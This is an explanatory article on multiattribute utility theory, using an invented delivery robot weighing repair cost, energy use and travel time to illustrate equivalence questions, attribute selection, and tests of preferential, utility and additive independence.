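# Building a utility function from several attributes: damage, energy use, time, and the trade-offs a formula encodes

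## What a utility function over several attributes does

Multiattribute utility theory is the part of decision analysis that deals with choices whose results are hard to predict and differ in several respects. For example, a robot that carries samples across a site may have to choose between two routes. The short route crosses a yard where a moving vehicle could hit and damage the robot. The long route avoids the yard but takes more time and uses more battery charge. Damage, energy and time come in different units, so the robot can't simply add them up. A utility function gives each possible result a single number, scaled so that the route with the highest average number is the right one to take.

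The robot and its figures are invented for this example. Damage is the repair cost, from 0 to 10,000 euros. Energy runs from 100 to 500 watt-hours and time from 10 to 70 minutes, and less is better on all three. The robot calculates with its operator's preferences.

| Result | Damage (euros) | Energy (watt-hours) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, no collision (also the best possible result) | 0 | 100 | 10 |
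| Long route | 0 | 300 | 40 |
| Short route, collision | 8,000 | 200 | 40 |
| Worst possible result | 10,000 | 500 | 70 |

### Outcomes, lotteries and two kinds of number

An attribute is one measured aspect of a result. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes it as a scale that shows how far the decision maker has achieved one objective. An outcome is a list of levels, one for each attribute. In this example, the long route always leads to the outcome (0, 300, 40). A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The short route is a lottery. If the chance of a collision is 10 per cent, it yields (0, 100, 10) with probability 0.9 and (8,000, 200, 40) with probability 0.1.

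A value function only ranks sure outcomes, giving better outcomes higher numbers. According to Keeney, a utility function also ranks sure outcomes, and its expected value, the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities, ranks lotteries.

An agent needs only a value function when every action has a known result. Some uncertain choices do not require a utility function either. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) describes cases of dominance, such as an option whose worst possible outcome is better than the other option's best. The robot does need a utility function, because the short route is better than the long one if nothing goes wrong and worse if something does.

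A ranking of outcomes can fail to settle which action to take when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the operator ranks the clean short run first, the long route second and the collision third. The scores 100, 99 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do 100, 1 and 0. If the short route has a 10 per cent chance of collision, it averages 90 on either set of scores, while the long route gets 99 on the first and 1 on the second. The two sets therefore recommend opposite routes. *Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1968), a survey of the field, explains that numbers representing only a ranking can be replaced by any others that preserve the order, so the sizes of the gaps between them carry no information. *2534 Lecture 2*, from a University of Toronto course, makes the same point with a robot that fetches drinks. The robot may face a 30-minute delay if nobody has made coffee, has enough charge to check only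 one place, and runs a 5 per cent risk of damage in the coffee room against 1 per cent at the vending machine. Each of its actions is a lottery over outcomes, and ranking the outcomes does not settle which lottery to take.

### The equivalence question

The ranking does not measure how much better one outcome is than another when the agent must take risks to get it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed in the 1940s that preferences among lotteries provide that measure if they obey a few axioms. Abbas presents the axioms as five working rules, adapted from the decision analyst Ronald Howard.

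1. The agent can list the possible outcomes of each action and give each one a probability.
2. The agent can rank the outcomes from best to worst, with ties allowed and without cycles.
3. For any outcome B that lies between a better A and a worse C, there is some probability of A, with C as the alternative, that makes the gamble exactly as good as having B for certain.
4. The agent may replace B by that gamble wherever B turns up.
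5. Between two gambles on the same two outcomes, the agent takes the one with the higher chance of the better outcome.

An analyst can turn the third rule into a question for the operator. The operator chooses between the long route's outcome for certain (no damage, 300 watt-hours, 40 minutes) and a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst possible outcome otherwise. The operator would take the gamble at p = 0.99 and the sure outcome at p = 0.5, and would be indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 0.90, the long route's outcome has utility 0.90. Suppose the same question about the collision gives 0.30. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, because the gamble gives the best outcome for certain at p = 1 and the worst at p = 0.

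With a 10 per cent chance of collision, the short route gives the best outcome with probability 0.9 and the collision with probability 0.1. The fourth rule allows the operator to replace the collision with its equivalent gamble, which has a 0.30 chance of the best outcome. Only the best and worst outcomes then remain, and the total chance of the best one is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.93. The long route is equivalent to a 0.90 chance of the best outcome, so by the fifth rule the robot should take the short route.

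The figure 0.93 is also the short route's expected utility. For a lottery that gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and Abbas shows that this sum always equals the chance of the best outcome in the equivalent two-outcome gamble. So averaging is no extra assumption about how a cautious or a bold agent ought to behave. It follows from the substitutions. If the chance of collision rises to 20 per cent, the short route falls to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.86 and the long route wins. The two routes tie when the chance is one in seven, about 14 per cent.

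This argument holds for any number of attributes, because the operator compares whole outcomes. The rules allow a function of any shape, as long as it assigns higher numbers to better outcomes.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 200 and subtract 50, the best outcome scores 150, the long route 130 and the collision 10. At a 10 per cent chance of collision, the short route now averages 136, still ahead of 130. Multiplying by any positive number and adding or subtracting a constant leaves every choice unchanged. A utility of 0 marks the worst outcome in the range, which need not be worthless, and an outcome with utility 0.8 is not twice as good as one with 0.4. Only comparisons between differences stay the same when the scale changes. On any such scale, the step from the long route up to the clean short run is one sixth of the step from the collision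 up to the long route.

### Why pricing everything in euros does not finish the job

One shortcut is to express every outcome as a sum of money. Abbas considers a monetary value function convenient because it lets the decision maker put a price on exchanging one outcome for another. Suppose the operator considers the long route as bad as a repair bill of 1,500 euros after an otherwise perfect run, and the collision, including its lost time and energy, as bad as a bill of 9,250 euros. These figures rank the outcomes correctly, and the differences between them are meaningful.

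Expected cost and expected utility can rank the two routes differently. At a 15 per cent chance of collision, the short route has an expected cost of about 1,388 euros, less than the long route's 1,500. But the operator's answers to the equivalence questions give the short route an expected utility of 0.895, against 0.90 for the long route, because the operator dislikes the risk of a large loss more than the average cost reflects. *Foundations of Computational Agents* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) gives a sharper example of the same attitude, in which an agent prefers 300,000 dollars to an even chance of a million or nothing, although the gamble is worth 500,000 on average.

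*Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Sarin, 1979) covers a related idea, the "measurable" value function. Differences between this function's values represent how strongly an agent prefers one sure outcome to another. But the strength of those preferences does not determine how willing the agent is to gamble.

A value function can still be used to build a utility function. Abbas describes doing this by first settling the value V of each outcome, then asking equivalence questions about V alone and drawing one curve from value to utility. In the robot's case, the operator would answer questions about bills. The value function and this curve together determine the operator's attitude to risk on damage, energy and time, so the attitude to risk on any one of them can't be adjusted separately.

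### How much the axioms ask

Abbas argues that an agent who maximises some other score, or minimises the largest possible regret, must break one of the rules, and asks the reader which one. The question is fair, but some rules are easier to give up than others.

The ban on cyclic preferences has the strongest defence. Poole and Mackworth defend it with the "money pump": an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started with less money. They defend completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two outcomes, by arguing that an agent has to act, and that by acting it expresses a preference whether it means to or not. This argument is weaker, since a choice under pressure may reveal very little. Fishburn reports that several authors rejected completeness because complex alternatives are so hard to compare. He also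 presents the opposing view that this difficulty is a reason to help people work out their preferences.

The third rule fails for anyone who refuses to trade one attribute for any amount of the others. An operator might insist that no saving of time or energy could justify even the smallest added chance of damage. Then no probability short of certainty makes the gamble as good as the sure outcome, and a single utility number cannot express the preference. Fishburn's example is a prisoner of war who will not reveal vital information under any torture. For these cases he describes a list of numbers, which the agent compares in strict order of importance. Few practical problems look like this, and he thinks the applications are limited. Most operators who say that damage "must never happen" still accept some risk of it when they let the robot leave its dock.

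The best-known evidence against the axioms concerns substitution. In a problem the economist Maurice Allais presented in 1953, many people prefer a sure million dollars to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.11 u(1 million) to be greater than 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

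Poole and Mackworth accept that people choose in this way, and that prospect theory, a rival account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, predicts human choices better. They still use expected utility for artificial agents, arguing that a good description of human behaviour need not be a good design for a machine. That argument is sound as far as it goes, but the robot's numbers come from a human operator, who may answer the equivalence questions inconsistently. Fishburn advises revising one of the judgments when this happens. He notes that the theory can show that two answers conflict, but not which one to change.

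### A thousand questions, and how theorists reduced them

An operator can score three outcomes by answering an equivalence question for each, but a real robot would meet many more. Ten levels each of damage, energy use and time combine into 1,000 outcomes. The utilities of the best and worst are set by definition, which leaves 998 questions that would take more than sixteen hours at a minute each. A fourth attribute with ten levels would multiply the number of outcomes by ten. Abbas calls the task tedious. Keeney divided decision analysis into four steps: structuring the problem, putting numbers on the uncertainties, putting numbers on the preferences, and evaluating the alternatives. Keeney judged putting numbers on the preferences to be the weakest step whenever there were several objectives.

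Scoring each attribute separately and combining the scores with a formula reduces the number of questions the operator must answer. Three attributes with ten levels each have eight levels per attribute between worst and best, so they require 24 questions, plus three to set the scaling constants, for a total of 27. This method is valid only if the operator's preferences satisfy certain independence conditions, which roughly means that preferences about one attribute do not depend on the levels of the others.

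Theorists worked out those conditions over about a decade. Rating schemes that added up separate scores were already common when Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, observed that most of them assumed independence, often without saying so, and that nobody had yet defined it satisfactorily in terms of gambles. He gave a definition and proved that, when independence holds, utility is a sum of single-attribute terms. Ralph Keeney looked for a less demanding condition in his 1969 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supervised by Howard Raiffa of Harvard. He drew on the thesis for *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions* (1971), and in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) he derived more general formulas that include the sum as a special case. Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility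 Functions* (1974) gave conditions that a decision maker could realistically check, since each involves only trade-offs between two attributes or lotteries over one. It also applied the theory to the airport facilities of Mexico City, using six attributes. In 1975 he wrote that the procedures for using the theory were still not well developed. Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gave the theory a book-length treatment, and Abbas took the condition of utility independence from it more than thirty years later.

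## Choosing and measuring the attributes

Before the operator can score a run, someone has to decide which aspects to score and in what units. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, complain that people typically give this choice too little thought. Making it takes four steps, which are listing what matters, separating the ends from the means, picking a measure for each end, and fixing the worst and best level of each measure.

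### From a list of concerns to a few ends

Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*, describe two ways to draw up the list. The operator can work from the top down, splitting the overall aim of a good delivery run into parts, or from the bottom up, comparing the two routes and noting how they differ. The two methods can produce different lists, so trying both is worthwhile. People also leave things out, and Franco and Montibeller warn that decision makers may need prompting. They draw on a study by Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) of how well people can list their own objectives for a decision.

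A long list of attributes can lead to splitting bias, where a concern tends to get more weight when it appears as several items instead of one. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a paper on river rehabilitation, describes one way to limit this bias. Experts worked from broad objectives down to narrow ones and rated each attribute as essential, very valuable or desirable. The final list kept only the attributes that at least one expert had rated essential.

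*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) suggests these attributes for self-driving cars: progress towards the destination, driving time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects on the world outside. The robot's operator might begin with a similar list: damage, distance from other vehicles, speed, delay, energy use and battery wear. The operator can then ask why each item matters. Distance from other vehicles matters because it prevents collisions, which cause damage. Speed matters because it reduces delay. Battery wear matters because the battery will have to be replaced, and that expense belongs with the repair costs under damage. This leaves damage, delay and energy use, though energy use needs a closer look.

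Sometimes the attributes are fixed before the objectives are identified. For example, the robot's manufacturer may supply only a log of motor current, distance and sudden stops. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* covers this case. The decision maker identifies the objectives that the attributes relate to, builds a model that predicts each objective from the attributes, and then applies preferences to the predicted objectives.

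### Direct and indirect value

*On the Use of Utility Theory in Engineering Design* (Abbas and Cadenbach, 2018) distinguishes between attributes of direct and indirect value, a distinction Abbas takes from Howard. A direct value attribute is one the decision maker still cares about once all uncertainty is resolved. An indirect value attribute matters only because it carries information about a direct one or changes its probabilities. The paper's test for a company is whether it would accept a lower profit in exchange for a better level of the variable. For the robot, the test is whether the operator would give up any money or time to save energy if the damage and the delay were already certain.

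If the operator cares about energy only because electricity costs money, that cost belongs in the same total as the repair bill. At 0.30 euros per kilowatt-hour, the difference between using 100 and 500 watt-hours is 12 cents. A separate energy attribute would count that money twice, and with a substantial weight it could lead the robot to risk hundreds of euros of damage to save a few cents. Abbas and Cadenbach argue that money from every source should go into one sum, and they criticise design studies that score the cost of taking a product apart separately from the cost of putting it back together. Abbas gives the example of a buyer comparing two houses with the same total cost, who should not care how much of it goes on maintenance unless low maintenance is a source of pride in itself.

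Energy may instead matter because a flat battery strands the robot. Suppose a route normally takes 40 minutes but carries a 10 per cent chance of a flat battery, which would stretch the run to 70. The average delay from stranding is 3 minutes, and the time attribute already includes it. If the operator also penalises the route's energy use by the equivalent of 3 minutes for the same reason, the robot will accept a detour of up to 6 minutes to avoid an average delay of 3. In this case, the robot needs energy use to predict the chance of stranding, but the utility function should not include it as a separate attribute.

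In the third case, the operator values saving energy for its own sake. Abbas and Cadenbach contrast an environmental non-profit, which values environmental impact directly, with a typical profit-maximising company, which counts only the costs of complying with the rules and the effect on sales. The rest of the example assumes that the robot's operator is a research station that has promised to cut its energy use and would accept a slightly longer run to do so. Energy therefore stays in as an attribute. Delay stays in for the same reason, because the researchers waiting for the samples would rather have them sooner even if nobody's wages depended on it.

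Scoring the means separately can also distort a comparison without any obvious repetition. A 600-metre route at 1 metre per second and a 1,200-metre route at 2 metres per second both take 10 minutes. If the operator cares only about arrival time, the two routes should score the same, but scoring distance and speed separately will generally give them different overall scores. Abbas and Cadenbach make this point with electrical power, which equals the square of the current times the resistance. A current of 2 amperes through 1 ohm gives 4 watts, and so does 1 ampere through 4 ohms. Multiplying separate utilities for current and resistance generally gives the two settings different scores, even when only the power matters.

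### Natural, constructed and proxy measures

Once the ends are clear, each needs a measure. A natural measure, such as euros or minutes, is in general use and everyone reads it the same way. An analyst builds a constructed measure for the decision at hand. In Franco and Montibeller's example, a company choosing a site for a factory in Brazil rates the supply of skilled labour using descriptions that range from plenty of workers with experience in similar plants to none available without training. A proxy measures something related to the end. The same company wants planning permission, and its proxy is the number of months the application would take.

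Franco and Montibeller prefer natural measures to constructed ones and direct measures to proxies, where a good one exists. Scoring a proxy mixes facts with preferences. Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, start from Keeney and Raiffa's argument that assessing a utility function over proxies is a complex task. Speed at impact, for example, is an easy proxy for damage, but a slow collision might cost 100 euros to repair if it hits the bumper and 4,000 if it hits the camera mast. An operator who scores impact speed has to estimate the likely repair bills and judge how bad they are, all in one answer. If the robot later gets a padded bumper, the scores will be wrong even though the operator's preferences haven't changed. It is safer to use impact speed to predict the repair bill and then score the bill.

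### Four ways to measure damage

**Repair cost** is a natural measure of damage and easy to compare with other spending. If the operator pays only for the robot, the cost also has a clear upper limit, which is the price of a new robot (say, 10,000 euros). But it leaves out other harm, such as lost samples or a bruised pedestrian, and the weeks the robot spends in the workshop.

**A severity scale** can include some of these. The operator might define level 0 as no damage, 1 as scratches, 2 as a broken part on a robot that still drives, 3 as a robot that can't move, and 4 as a write-off. The scale is useful when nobody has reliable repair prices. It leaves out differences within a level, so a 200-euro part and a 3,000-euro part may both count as 2. The numbers only rank the levels, so the operator has to answer an equivalence question about each one before the robot can average them.

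**Injury to people** needs its own measure. The simplest is the number of people hurt, but this counts a bruise the same as a death. Abbas describes a finer scale from medicine, which uses trade-off questions to convert a state of health into an equivalent length of healthy life. This scale distinguishes a bruise from a lasting disability, but it doesn't measure damage to the robot, and it requires difficult judgments about how much life a person would give up to avoid each condition.

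Abbas and Cadenbach reject **the probability of a collision** as an attribute, although it seems to measure damage and often appears in engineering scores, sometimes under the name of reliability. By the end of a run the robot has either collided or not, so the probability describes a lottery over outcomes rather than an outcome. It also leaves out how bad the collision would be, so a 10 per cent chance of a scratch gets the same value as a 10 per cent chance of a write-off.

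Adding the probability as an extra attribute can reverse a choice. At a 10 per cent chance of collision, the short route scored 0.93 against the long route's 0.90. If a cautious engineer subtracts another 0.05 from the short route because a 10 per cent chance feels risky, its score drops to 0.88 and the robot takes the long route. Lowering the collision's utility from 0.30 to −0.20 would have the same effect, but it would rate the collision below the worst possible outcome, which the operator never did. The figure of 0.30 came from a question about gambles, so it already includes the operator's dislike of the risk.

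Whether a collision happened is a legitimate attribute because it describes an outcome. If every collision reduces utility by the same amount, the average loss is proportional to the probability of a collision, and a designer may be right to minimise that probability. Problems arise if the score also counts the collision's consequences, or if the penalty rises faster than the probability.

### Damage to a robot and harm to a person

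The hypothetical yard is closed to pedestrians and its vehicles have no drivers, so repair cost can measure all the damage. On most sites a collision could also hurt someone, so the operator has to decide whether injuries and repairs should share one attribute, and whether they should enter the same utility function.

A shared attribute would price an injury in euros and add it to the repair bill. This is simple, but the records would not distinguish an 8,000-euro repair from an injury priced at 8,000 euros. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy* recommends noting whether an incident involving an automated vehicle harmed or could have harmed people, and says those incidents will probably need more scrutiny than a rule violation by an empty vehicle. A shared scale must also be long enough to include injuries. If the operator treats a serious injury as equal to a million euros,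 the robot's entire repair range takes up 1 per cent of the scale, and equivalence questions about ordinary repairs become very hard to answer. Separate attributes avoid both problems. Abbas and Cadenbach use them in an example of a company that cares about both its profit and the number of injuries.

Measuring injuries and repair costs separately does not remove the trade-off between them, because a utility function that includes both implies some rate at which lower repair costs compensate for injuries. Supporters of a single function can argue that the robot's behaviour implies a rate anyway. Suppose the robot accepts an extra one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone to save 100 euros of expected damage, but refuses a one-in-10,000 chance for the same saving. If it decides by average outcomes, it is treating an injury as equivalent to a loss of between 1 million and 100 million euros.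 Writing the rate down lets other people see it and object.

Several researchers have built functions of this kind for automated vehicles. *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* presents a general tree of objectives, with possible attributes and utility functions, and each stakeholder can adapt all three to fit an ethical view. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, aim to capture the public's moral preferences in one function. These projects show that a single function is feasible, but they do not settle whose preferences it should contain.

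That is the stronger objection, because the person who might get hurt is usually not the person who answers the equivalence questions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* argues that a utility function for driving should fit the interests of many stakeholders, who vary with the context. Abbas and Cadenbach say that a company should maximise its own utility function, using its customers' wishes only to forecast profit. This makes sense for choosing a product's features but works badly for a bystander, who buys nothing and whose injury may cost the company only what a court awards. Other critics reject any rate of exchange and would instead set an absolute limit on the risk to people.

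There are strong reasons to measure injuries separately, whether or not a single function is used. The case for using one depends on whether the operator can openly state the rate at which it trades injuries against the other attributes and defend that rate to the people at risk.

### Checking the measures and fixing their limits

Keeney and Gregory say a good attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The table applies these five properties to the robot, using Franco and Montibeller's explanations of each.

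| Property | Damage (repair cost, euros) | Energy (watt-hours) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous: a clear link between a result and its description | Yes, once the operator decides whose bills count | Yes, if the meter is always at the battery | Yes, if the clock always starts at dispatch and stops at delivery |
| Comprehensive: covers the full range of possible results | Covers everything up to a write-off, but not lost samples | Covers any run on one charge | Covers any run, including a rescue |
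| Direct: describes the result itself | Yes, for money spent | Yes, because saving energy is an end here | Yes |
| Operational: the data exist and people can make trade-offs | Needs past repair records | Needs a battery meter | Needs only a clock |
| Understandable: people can grasp it and explain it | Yes | Less so | Yes |

The most serious gap is in the damage attribute, which leaves out lost samples. If the researchers can collect new samples, the operator can add the cost of replacing the lost ones to the bill; otherwise, lost samples need their own attribute. Energy has a smaller problem. Few people have a feel for watt-hours, so it helps to tell the operator that the full range of 400 watt-hours would run a 100-watt lamp for four hours.

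Other fields use similar checks. *Mind the gap*, a study of prostate cancer treatment, required its list of attributes to be complete and free of overlap, and arrived at eight in four groups.

The last step is to set the limits of each scale. Franco and Montibeller recommend running each scale from the minimum acceptable level to the maximum feasible one, and warn that poorly specified limits distort the trade-offs. The robot's energy scale runs from 100 watt-hours, the amount used on the fastest possible run, to 500, the battery's capacity. Its time scale runs from 10 minutes, the length of that fastest run, to 70, by which time a technician brings in any stranded robot and its samples. If the operator set the worst damage at 5,000 euros, the 8,000-euro collision would be off the scale, and a robot that rounded it down to 5,000 would take too many risks in the yard. A limit of 100,000 euros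 would put every real repair within one tenth of the scale. The limits also affect how much weight each attribute should get, so the operator has to set them before assessing any scaling constants.

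## Testing whether the attributes can be treated separately

Analysts check three conditions to find out whether the operator can score damage, energy and time separately: preferential independence, utility independence and additive independence. They test each one by asking the operator a question, and the conditions get stricter in that order.

The conditions concern the operator's preferences, so they can hold even when the attributes are correlated. A longer route usually takes more time and more energy, for example, but the conditions require only that the operator feel the same about a ten-minute delay whether the robot has used 100 watt-hours or 500.

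### Preferential independence: trade-offs between sure outcomes

A set of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if preferences among levels of those attributes, when outcomes are certain, do not depend on the fixed levels of the rest. Each of the robot's attributes is preferentially independent of the others, because the operator always prefers less damage, less energy use and less time. In other problems, a single attribute can fail this test. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, describe a used-car buyer who prefers a large car to a small one if both have power steering, but may prefer the small car if neither does, because the large one is then hard to handle.

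Pairs of attributes are harder to test because they involve trade-offs. The analyst fixes damage at 0 and asks how much extra time the operator would accept to save 100 watt-hours. Suppose the operator considers 300 watt-hours and 30 minutes equally as good as 200 watt-hours and 34 minutes. The analyst then changes the damage to 10,000 euros in both outcomes and asks again. If the operator still considers them equally good, energy and time have passed this check. They fail if the operator would now accept 10 extra minutes for the same saving, for example because the wrecked robot will miss its next run even if it returns on time.

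A pair of attributes can fail the independence test even if each attribute passes alone. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer found an example in their own preferences about where to live. They preferred a farm an hour's drive from work to a city apartment 20 minutes away if a fast transit line was nearby, but preferred the apartment if there was no line. With or without the line, they would choose the farm if the drives were equally long, and the shorter drive if the homes were the same.

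### Utility independence: gambles with the other attributes fixed

A set of attributes is utility independent of the rest if preferences among lotteries over those attributes do not depend on the fixed levels of the rest. To test this for time, the analyst fixes damage at 0 euros and energy at 100 watt-hours. The operator then names the sure time that is as good as a 50-50 chance of 10 or 70 minutes. Suppose the answer is 45 minutes. The analyst then raises damage to 10,000 euros in both the gamble and the sure outcome and asks again. If the answer changes, time is not utility independent of damage.

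Keeney expresses the same idea through the risk premium, the amount a person gives up to avoid a gamble. The gamble on time averages 40 minutes, so an operator who accepts a certain 45 minutes instead gives up 5 minutes. Under utility independence, this premium is the same at every level of damage and energy use.

One matching answer proves little, so the analyst should also try other gambles, such as 10 or 40 minutes and 40 or 70 minutes, with damage at 5,000 euros and energy at 500 watt-hours. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer point out that even then, the tests can only rule a formula out, because the conditions cover infinitely many choices. They recommend choices that are easy to make and that give the decision maker every chance to break the condition.

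Utility independence can also run in one direction only. The table gives another operator's utilities for damage and time, with energy fixed.

| Damage | 10 minutes | 70 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 euros | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 euros | 0.2 | 0 |

Suppose that at every level of damage, the utility of a 45-minute run is halfway between the utilities of a 10-minute and a 70-minute run, and all other times keep their relative positions too. Time is then utility independent of damage, because the certain time that is as good as a given gamble over times is the same at every level of damage. But damage is not utility independent of time. On a 70-minute run, a certain 5,000 euros of damage and a 50-50 chance of 0 or 10,000 euros both have a utility of 0.3. On a 10-minute run, the certain damage has a utility of 0.8 and the gamble only 0.6. The analyst therefore has to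 test each direction separately.

### Additive independence: two coin tosses

Attributes are additively independent if preferences among lotteries depend only on each attribute's own probabilities, not on how the attributes vary together. The test compares two coin tosses with energy fixed.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss A | 0 euros, 10 minutes | 10,000 euros, 70 minutes |
| Toss B | 0 euros, 70 minutes | 10,000 euros, 10 minutes |

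Both tosses give an even chance of 0 or 10,000 euros of damage and an even chance of 10 or 70 minutes. They differ only in that toss A pairs good with good and bad with bad, while toss B pairs each good level with a bad one. If damage and time are additively independent, the operator must be indifferent between A and B. The definition in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* uses special pairs of gambles of this general kind.

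Indifference at the extreme levels is not enough either. *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, Panchal's lecture notes based on Keeney and Raiffa's book, allows one outcome to stay fixed but requires the indifference to hold for every level of the two attributes in the other. For the robot, the analyst might keep 10,000 euros of damage and 70 minutes as the bad outcome and replace the good one with 4,000 euros and 30 minutes. The analyst must then repeat the comparison for damage and energy and for energy and time, with the remaining attribute at several levels.

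Many people have good reasons not to be indifferent. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer describe a coin toss for a new Porsche or an old Volkswagen, with a larger sum of money added to one car and a smaller sum to the other. They expect most people to want the larger sum paired with the Volkswagen, so that either result is fairly good.

This condition is important to the robot's choice of route. On the short route, a clean run is best on damage, energy and time, and a collision is worse on all three. If the operator is not indifferent between A and B, adding separate scores will give the wrong utility for options like this one.

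### Which conditions imply which

Additive independence implies utility independence. If utility is a sum, a fixed level of damage adds the same amount to every option, so it can't change which gamble on time is better. Utility independence implies preferential independence, because a sure outcome is a gamble with one possible result. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues define preferential independence as utility independence restricted to sure outcomes in *Utility Independence of Multiattribute Utility Theory is Equivalent to Standard Sequence Invariance* (2011).

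Neither implication works in reverse. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer give an example of preferential independence without utility independence. A person who always prefers more money, with or without a colour television, satisfies preferential independence. Suppose this person can choose between a 50-50 gamble on winning 100 dollars or losing 50, and 15 dollars for certain. If the television comes with both options, the person may take the gamble, because the television would be some consolation for a loss. Without the television, the same person may take the 15 dollars.

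*Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) covers preferences in which the trade-offs among any subset of attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. Adding up scores can then rank outcomes that are certain, but the utility function may come from a wider family of formulas. An operator whose answers to every trade-off question satisfy this condition can rank completed runs by a sum, but may still need a different formula to choose between risky routes.

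*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) gives an example of utility independence without additive independence. A person's utility is 5 when healthy and wealthy, 2 when only healthy, 1 when only wealthy and 0 when neither. Each attribute is utility independent of the other, because a higher chance of health is better whatever the person's wealth, and a higher chance of wealth is better whatever the person's health. Additive independence would also require expected utility to depend only on the separate chances of health and of wealth. Those chances are one half each in three different gambles, but the expected utilities differ. An even chance of having both or neither gives 2.5, four equally likely combinations give 2, and an even chance of being only healthy or only wealthy gives 1.5.

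Utility independence is easy to satisfy when an attribute has only two levels, such as healthy or not, because gambles on it can differ only in the chance of each level. Panchal gives a formula that also satisfies it for attributes with many levels, in which utility is the product of two attributes' levels, each raised to a power. In the simplest case, each attribute runs from 1 to 10 and utility is one level times the other. A 50-50 chance of 1 or 10 on one attribute is then as good as a certain 5.5 on it, whatever the level of the other. But the combination of levels still matters. An even chance of both at 10 or both at 1 has an average utility of 50.5, while an even chance of the first at 10 and the second at 1, or the reverse, averages 10, even though each attribute has the same chance of 1 or 10 in both gambles.

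### What "multiplicative independence" means

The condition behind the multiplicative form is mutual utility independence, which requires every subset of the attributes to be utility independent of the rest. For the robot, damage, energy and time must each be utility independent of the other two, and each pair must be utility independent of the remaining attribute. Bacchus and Grove state that utility is then either a product or a sum of single-attribute terms, for reasons the next section explains. Some people call the condition "multiplicative independence", which is misleading because it suggests that utility can't be a sum.

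Pairs of attributes need to be tested as well as single attributes. If each attribute is utility independent of the rest but the pairs have not been shown to be, Bacchus and Grove note that only a weaker formula follows, with many more constants to cover possible interactions. The example of the farm and the apartment shows how a pair can fail the test without anyone noticing.

But the analyst does not have to test all six requirements. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* contains Keeney's result that it is enough to make as many assumptions as there are attributes, if the analyst chooses the right ones. For the robot, these three would do:

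1. Trade-offs between time and energy do not depend on damage.
2. Trade-offs between time and damage do not depend on energy.
3. Preferences among gambles on time do not depend on damage or energy.

The first two conditions concern preferential independence and the third concerns utility independence. Damage or energy could replace time in all three, so the analyst can build the list around whichever attribute the operator finds easiest to think about. With only two attributes, each must be utility independent of the other.

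If the three assumptions hold, comparing tosses A and B once is enough to determine whether the utility function can be a sum, because indifference between one such pair implies indifference between all the others. The full check for the robot therefore consists of two kinds of trade-off question and one kind of gamble on time, each repeated at different levels, and one pair of coin tosses.

### How often people pass the tests

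People's choices in experiments have tended to violate additive independence. Von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, offered 18 students and staff at the University of Southern California coin tosses for up to 16 gallons of petrol and 10 pounds of minced beef, and played some of the gambles for real. In one question, the first toss gave 16 gallons of petrol on heads and 10 pounds of beef on tails. The second gave nothing on heads and both prizes on tails. Additive independence implies indifference between the two, because each prize is equally likely in both tosses. Each person answered twice, and only 8 per cent of the answers were indifferent, while 81 per cent favoured the first toss, which guaranteed a prize.

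Across six versions of the question, between 53 and 83 per cent of answers favoured the more balanced toss. When the amount of beef was the same on heads and tails, the two tosses were equivalent, and participants were indifferent in between 94 and 100 per cent of answers, so carelessness alone does not explain the preference for balance. One participant was indifferent in all 90 questions. He had worked out cash values and averaged them, and he said the stakes were too small to matter. When von Winterfeldt multiplied the amounts by ten, this participant also preferred the balanced tosses.

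Sums can still predict people's preferences fairly well. Von Winterfeldt reviews earlier experiments, with prizes including apartments and used cars, in which people violated the additive condition but a sum still matched most of their judgments. One likely reason is that a sum always gives a higher score to an option that is better on every attribute, and many options differ mainly in that way. The robot's operator can rely on this only to a limited extent, because the choice between the short and long routes depends on how often good and bad levels occur together.

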